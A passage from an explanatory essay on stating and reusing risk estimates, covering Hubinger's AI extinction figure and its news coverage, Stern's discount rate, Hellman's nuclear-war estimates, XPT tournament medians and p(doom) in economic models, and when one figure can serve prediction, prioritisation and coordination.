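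People who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign the statement, because it gave no probability. A version claiming a risk of at least 10% would probably have lost many signatures, since only 38% to 51% of the AI researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave a figure that high. Narayanan and Kapoor strongly disagree with the statement but call it "admirably blunt", because its signatories expressed a fear without presenting it as a measurement.

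The drawback is that the signatories agreed on very little, since "global priority" doesn't specify how much money to spend or how long to delay a product. The open letter of July 2026 made a more specific request, for the technical and governance tools needed to slow AI research. People with very different estimates could support this because having the tools doesn't commit anyone to using them.

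A joint statement can leave out the probability if its purpose is to show broad support for an action. Someone who wants others to examine their belief should give a probability, with enough detail for readers to know what it means.

### What a published estimate should state

A published estimate should state the event, the deadline, the assumed level of mitigation, the method, the range and the intended use. The first three belong in the same sentence as the number, because people who repeat the number will probably drop whatever comes later.

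The Los Angeles Times changed Hubinger's estimate in two ways when it covered his post. Its headline shortened "more than 10%" to "10%", which turned a lower bound into a point estimate. The summary above the article changed "within the next decade" to "this decade". If "this decade" means by the end of 2029, the period ends more than six years earlier, and the average annual risk needed to reach 10% rises from about 1% to about 3%.

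*Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) also left out "more than", and its summary added the condition "without proper safeguards", which Hubinger had not stated. That condition could greatly change the overall risk. If proper safeguards would remove the whole risk and have a 50% chance of arriving in time, a 10% risk without them is a 5% risk overall.

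Stating the method matters because readers should treat a personal judgement differently from a model's output. Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to explain their process and evidence, and praise the XPT for doing so. Giving a range shows how confident the forecaster is in the number, and stating the intended use helps readers avoid mistakes like treating Stern's 10% as a forecast.

Hubinger's claim could be rewritten like this, with the gaps marked:

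Evan Hubinger thinks there is a more than 10% chance that AI will kill all humans by 8 September 2036. He doesn't say whether this includes people using AI as a weapon, or how much safety research, regulation and slowing down he assumes. The figure is his personal judgement and not an official estimate by Anthropic. His reasons include the lack of a plan for aligning superintelligence and the faster than expected progress towards AI that improves itself, but he doesn't explain how he got from these reasons to 10%. He gives no upper bound. He published the figure in support of a colleague's warning, without saying whether he also meant it as a guide to policy or spending.

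Hubinger did not state a baseline, and that omission affects the meaning of his estimate most. If he assumed that companies would keep racing, a slowdown like the one Amodei proposed four days later might bring the risk below 10%. If he had already allowed for a slowdown, the risk without one would be higher than the figure he gave.

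## Using one estimate for more than one purpose

One estimate can serve for prediction, prioritisation and coordination if it is somebody's honest credence in the relevant event and none of the decisions depends on its exact size. Many published figures don't meet those conditions because they were deliberately set high or low to make an argument harder for critics to dismiss. Using such a figure in a different argument can be rash, even if it was a cautious choice in the original one.

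### Stern's discount rate

Stern's extinction rate of 0.1% a year, or about 9.5% a century, is a well-documented example. If Rowe and Beard are right that Stern chose the highest rate he could justify, he made his own case for cutting emissions harder to prove. The same high rate makes it easier to argue for spending more money on preventing extinction.

Stern's argument could also hold despite a large error in the extinction rate. If the true rate were 0.01% a year, a benefit a century away would keep 99% of its weight instead of 90%, which would make his case a little stronger. But the forecast probability of extinction within a century would fall from 9.5% to 1%.

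A 2016 report by the Global Priorities Project, a group working on catastrophic risks, said the Stern Review had "suggested" a 0.1% annual chance of extinction. A full-page quotation in the same report called the figure an "estimate", as Sandman recounts in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016). The report concluded that an extinction event was more than five times as likely as a car crash to kill a typical person. The Atlantic based an article on the comparison. Geier (2016) wrote in *Don’t Worry About Car Crashes, You’re Just Going to Die in an Extinction Event*, published in Fortune, that the Stern Review believed the figure.

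A critic on Tumblr then pointed out that Stern had only assumed the rate for a modelling exercise. The Global Priorities Project published a correction, and The Atlantic revised its article. The Atlantic's note about the error gave the figure as .01, ten times too high.

A rough check would have shown how strong the claim was. About 0.75% of people die each year. If extinction added 0.1% a year on average, it would account for more than a tenth of all expected deaths. That could be true, but anyone asserting it should have evidence.

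Sandman calls Stern's figure arbitrary. Rowe and Beard think it was strongly influenced by the astronomer Martin Rees, who wrote in 2003 that present civilisation had no better than even odds of surviving the century. If they are right, Stern's figure has some basis in expert opinion, but Rees was estimating the survival of civilisation, which could collapse without humanity going extinct. The two figures would also not be independent, so a reviewer who averaged them would partly be counting Rees twice.

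Sandman thinks the Global Priorities Project's main point still holds after the correction. People take precautions against car crashes even though crashes are unlikely, so they might sensibly do the same for global catastrophes. This argument requires only that the risk is not negligible, so the report could have made it without Stern's number.

### Hellman's low figure

*How risky is nuclear optimism?* (Hellman, 2011) proposed that the US Congress ask the National Academies, which advise the government on scientific questions, to study the risk of nuclear war. To justify a study, Hellman only had to show that the risk was far above what people accept elsewhere. A modern nuclear power plant has less than a one in a million chance of catastrophic failure each year. Even the low end of Hellman's 2008 range for a full-scale nuclear war, 0.02% a year, is more than 200 times as high, so he compared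 the danger to having at least 200 such plants around your home.

*Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* explains how Hellman kept his estimate down. Kennedy's estimate of the odds of war in 1962 may already have referred to full-scale nuclear war. If so, the model doesn't need a separate step from the first use of a nuclear weapon to full-scale war, and the range is 0.2% to 1% a year. Hellman included the step anyway, "to avoid being seen as alarmist", which lowered the range to 0.02% to 0.5% a year.

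Rowe and Beard find the same caution in Hellman's choice of historical events. They say he left out the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Yom Kippur War of 1973 to avoid seeming alarmist. Hellman himself says he was working alone and simplified the model by covering only crises over Cuba.

The omission affects people who borrow from Hellman's model. The fault tree by Barrett and colleagues covers crises of any kind between the United States and Russia, but its most likely crisis rate, 2% a year, comes from Hellman's count of one crisis in 50 years. If the Berlin crisis and the 1973 war count as crises too, there were three in 50 years, and the most likely rate becomes 6%. Barrett and colleagues did not use Hellman's deliberately cautious final step, but they used a count that he had made for a narrower question.

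Hellman's figures also rose. According to Rowe and Beard, his 2011 article gave a 10% risk of nuclear war in the next century. That is about 0.1% a year, the midpoint of his 2008 range on a logarithmic scale. In his later chapter on risk assessment, Hellman put the risk from all causes at around 1% a year, or 63% a century. He may have changed his mind, but anyone who took the 10% as his full estimate would have used a figure well below what he came to believe.

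A deliberately low estimate can do the most harm when it is used to rank hazards. If another hazard had a 0.1% annual chance of causing a comparable disaster, nuclear war would rank below it at 0.02% a year and above it at 1%. A government that used the low figure would give less priority to nuclear war, the danger Hellman was trying to publicise.

### The one-in-ten-thousand assumption

Millett and Snyder-Beattie gave a laboratory pandemic a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming an existential catastrophe. In the sentence Rowe and Beard quote, they present this as an assumption made "for the purposes of this model". Rowe and Beard describe it as a realistic lower bound, which is a stronger claim because it requires good reason to think the true value isn't lower.

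Rowe and Beard consider extinction from a pandemic extremely unlikely, because people live all over the world and there are natural limits on how easily a pathogen can spread and how deadly it can be.

The case for biosecurity can hold even if the probability estimate is somewhat wrong. A safety programme that would be worth five times its cost if the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 10,000 would still break even at 1 in 50,000, and it would be worth even more if the chance were higher than 1 in 10,000.

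Using the same guess to argue for allowing risky research is dangerous. Combined with the pair's range for the annual chance of a pandemic, it implies a 0.00016% to 0.008% risk of existential catastrophe per century. A laboratory could cite this range as proof that its experiments hardly threaten humanity's future. Because a low guess favours allowing the research, a regulator should want one on the high side.

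A funder could make a similar mistake by comparing the 0.008% with Ord's 0.1% for nuclear war. Nuclear war would then look at least twelve times as dangerous as laboratory pandemics, and the funder might cut the biosecurity budget because of a number taken from an argument for biosecurity. Ord's own estimate for engineered pandemics, which covers every origin, is 33 times his estimate for nuclear war.

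### Tournament forecasts in a model of science

Economists who model catastrophic risk need probabilities and often borrow them. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024), written at Open Philanthropy, examines whether faster scientific progress is still good for people if it also brings engineered pandemics closer. It takes its risk figures from the XPT, the 2022 tournament of experts and superforecasters. Clancy calls these forecasts the "gold standard" for this risk because many people with relevant knowledge or good forecasting records debated them and had incentives to do well. He accepts that the forecasts could be wrong, but thinks critics should have to explain why he shouldn't start from them.

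With the borrowed forecasts, he can answer part of his question. If new technology could kill many people but never end civilisation, faster science would be worthwhile as long as the new dangers killed less than about 0.15% of people a year. The tournament's forecasts are well below that.

The estimates don't settle what to do about extinction. Clancy calculates that the experts' estimate of the annual risk of extinction is 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of his model, the experts' estimate means that people should not speed up science if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. If that threshold is inversely proportional to the risk, the superforecasters' estimate raises it to about 14,000 years.

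Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but that isn't a reason to use their number unchanged. Suppose you are 90% confident in the superforecasters' figure and 10% confident in the experts'. Your own estimate of the risk should be

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 140 = 14.9$$

times the superforecasters' figure. The break-even value then falls from 14,000 years to about 940. A small chance that the experts are right therefore has a large effect on the decision, and a model that uses only the preferred group's median leaves it out.

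The model also depends on when the danger comes. Clancy assumes that the annual risk will jump once many more people are able to engineer viruses. He reproduces the tournament's median forecasts for an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years. Treating each group's medians as one person's forecasts gives these approximate annual risks:

| Period | Superforecasters | Experts |
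|---|---|---|
| To the end of 2030 | 0.03% | 0.15% |
| 2031–2050 | 0.06% | 0.35% |
| 2051–2100 | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The two groups' estimates differ by a factor of five or six until 2050 and hardly at all after that. The experts seem to expect the danger to peak before the middle of the century, so a constant rate would misrepresent their view. Clancy considers the possibility that science will eventually reduce the danger, in which case faster progress might shorten the worst period.

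His reason for trusting the tournament also applies less well to the forecasts of extinction from engineered pathogens, because participants made them in the later survey without debating them in their teams.

### Personal p(doom) figures in economics

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) compares scenarios that range from extreme abundance to human extinction after an AI takeover. Growiec and Prettner ask how much extinction risk an imaginary planner who maximises human welfare would accept in exchange for faster economic growth. They find that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies large spending on AI safety. If nobody can reduce the risk to zero, the planner may prefer not to develop the technology.

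With this approach, nobody has to decide whose p(doom) is right, as long as every plausible figure leads to the same policy. But a "low" risk still has to be given a number, because in Jones's model of spending on AI risk, a country should spend 15.8% of its income if the risk is 1% and nothing if it is 0.1%.

The result also depends on how much better life could become. Suppose that a year of life today is worth 1 and a year of life amid AI-created abundance is worth $u$. If extinction is worth zero, the planner gains from developing AI when

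$$(1-p)\,u > 1$$

The planner accepts a risk of up to 20% if $u$ is 1.25, and up to 99% if $u$ is 100. Growiec and Prettner likewise find that the gains from AI can outweigh the risk of extinction only if there is no upper limit on how good life can get. For this decision, disagreement about the value of abundance can matter more than disagreement about whether p(doom) is 5% or 15%.

A published p(doom) should be used in such a model only if it refers to the same event. Growiec and Prettner distinguish the overall probability of extinction this century from the probability of extinction if transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people. Ord's 10% for AI allows for a 50% chance that human-level AI doesn't arrive within the period the estimate covers. In a model that starts after the AI has arrived, Ord's figure should be closer to 20%, and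 using 10% would halve the modelled risk.

An estimate also has to cover the same causes as the model it is used in. Growiec and Prettner model only AI takeovers and note that accidents and deliberate misuse would add to the total. Someone whose p(doom) is 10%, mainly because they fear terrorists will use AI to make a virus, might put the probability of a takeover at only 2%. Their 10% would be five times too high for this model, although it is a good answer to the usual p(doom) question.

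### Whether purpose should change an estimate

The Bayesian view of probability is the basis for a strong objection to the idea that prediction, prioritisation and coordination need different estimates. According to Rowe and Beard, nearly all researchers on existential risk accept this view, which holds that a person with given evidence has one credence in a given event. The person's purpose can affect how much effort they put into refining that credence and what they do afterwards, but it can't make the event more or less likely.

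Suppose an official treats a severe pandemic as 5% likely when asking for money and as 1% likely when approving a risky experiment. If the official believed both estimates, they should be willing to buy a contract for $5 that pays $100 if such a pandemic happens, and to sell the same contract for $1. Making both trades would lose them $4 whether or not the pandemic happened.

The objection is correct about beliefs, but a published estimate doesn't have to state everything its author believes. Someone whose credence is 1% can truthfully say that the risk is "at least 0.02%". They might choose the weaker claim because it needs fewer assumptions and more people will accept it. A modeller can also write "suppose the risk is 0.1%" without believing it.

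A group's estimate may not match any member's credence. The three governments planning against engineered pandemics could adopt 3% as a placeholder even though two of them think it is wrong. The superforecasters' median extinction estimates for separate hazards add up to less than half of their median estimate for all causes. One person whose estimates had this gap would have to correct them, unless they had other causes in mind.

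Group figures can also hide uncertainty. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the XPT results noticed that the 95% confidence intervals for total extinction risk were narrow, with the upper end only two to five times the lower. Another commenter explained that the intervals apply to the median forecast and leave out each forecaster's own uncertainty. With four times as many similar participants, the interval would be about half as wide, even if nobody had learned anything new about extinction. An economist who used this interval as the range of plausible risks would be far too confident.

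The objection still applies to one person or organisation making several decisions. A government shouldn't use 3% to justify a safety budget and 0.38% to approve a dangerous product if both figures refer to the same event under the same conditions. It can demand more evidence for one decision than for the other, but it should say so instead of changing the probability.

The objection also applies when an author adjusts a figure without saying so. If someone with a credence of 1% writes "the risk is 0.1%", readers will take this as a report of the author's belief, and that report is false. Readers who learn that experts do this may start correcting for it, and a reader who multiplies every expert's figure by ten will read an honest 2% as 20%. Hellman's label "lower bound" avoids the problem, as long as people who repeat the number keep the label.

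Some philosophers reject the objection's starting point because they think a reasonable person with very little evidence may have a range of credences rather than a single one. It would then be less arbitrary to use the bottom of the range for one decision and the top for another. But the person would still have to choose consistently, because a funder who used the top of the range for AI and the bottom for pandemics would favour AI for no good reason.

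### The XPT medians in all three uses

The median superforecaster in the XPT gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%.

The two groups' medians differ by a factor of almost eight, so they don't settle the probability as a prediction. The ordinary average of the medians is 1.7% and the geometric average is 1.1%, but both assume that the groups deserve equal trust. The questions resolved so far don't show which group is better at estimating extinction. If an insurer faced the same disagreement about an ordinary loss of $1 billion, its expected payout could be $3.8 million or $30 million, and a premium based on the lower figure might bankrupt it.

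The disagreement matters less for ranking hazards. Superforecasters gave nuclear war a 0.074% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and a comment on the institute's announcement gives the nuclear experts' figure as 0.55%. AI is therefore about 5.1 times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction by the superforecasters' medians, and 5.5 times by the experts'. The ratios are close because the experts' figures are much higher for both hazards, by a similar factor. Superforecasters also considered AI more likely to cause extinction than engineered pathogens, which they put at 0.01%, or any of the remaining hazards.

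But the ranking depends on taking both figures from the same group. A funder who took the AI figure from the superforecasters and the nuclear figure from the experts would compare 0.38% with 0.55% and rank nuclear war first. Even the experts' figures come from two sets of specialists, each judging its own field, and either set could be exaggerating the hazard it studies.

The ranking also depends on the event. For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, superforecasters gave 4% to nuclear war and 2.13% to AI, while the specialists ranked AI higher, at 12% against 8% for nuclear war. A funder who mainly wants to prevent extinction can start with AI whichever group is right. For a funder who cares equally about every death in a large disaster, the choice depends more on which group is right.

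The funder also needs to know how much each programme would achieve. Suppose one programme removes a hundredth of the extinction risk from AI and another, at the same cost, removes a tenth of the extinction risk from nuclear war. The nuclear programme reduces risk more on both groups' medians, by 0.0074 percentage points compared with 0.0038 for the AI programme on the superforecasters' figures, and by 0.055 compared with 0.03 on the experts'. If a programme at this price must remove at least 0.01 percentage points to be worth funding, only the experts' medians justify funding either one.

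For coordination, the result depends on the threshold. The lower of the two medians is 0.38%, so both groups could support a policy that is worthwhile at any risk above 0.1%, but they could not agree that the risk is above 1%.

Even agreement that the risk exceeds 0.1% is fragile, since a quarter of superforecasters gave 0.12% or less. The format of the question could also matter, as it did in the experiment on members of the public. One commenter on the announcement imagined that using odds might lower superforecasters' estimates a thousandfold and experts' ten-thousandfold. The medians would then be 0.00038% and 0.0003%, almost equal and far below the threshold. Nobody has shown an effect nearly this large in either group, but a fourfold drop would be enough to put the median superforecaster below 0.1%.

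### Questions to ask before reusing a number

Anyone reusing an estimate should first check what its author used it for and whether it depends on an earlier estimate. A figure the author deliberately set high or low also needs checking, because the cautious direction may be different for the new decision. For example, Stern's high rate and Hellman's low one were both cautious for their original purposes.

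Then try the decision with a figure ten times higher and one ten times lower. If the choice stays the same, a rough estimate may be good enough. If it changes, the remaining questions depend on the use:

| Use | What it requires | Questions to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | An honest credence in a defined event by a stated date | Are the event, deadline and mitigation baseline the same? Is the figure a belief, a bound or an assumption? Does its range include forecasters' own uncertainty? |
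| Prioritisation | Comparable estimates of how much each programme reduces risk, and its cost | Do the figures come from the same people and method? Do any causes overlap? Is the best programme worth its cost, or only better than the others? |
| Coordination | A figure or threshold that enough of the parties accept for a stated action | Whose estimate is closest to the threshold? Does everyone know if the figure is a placeholder? What would make the parties revise it? |
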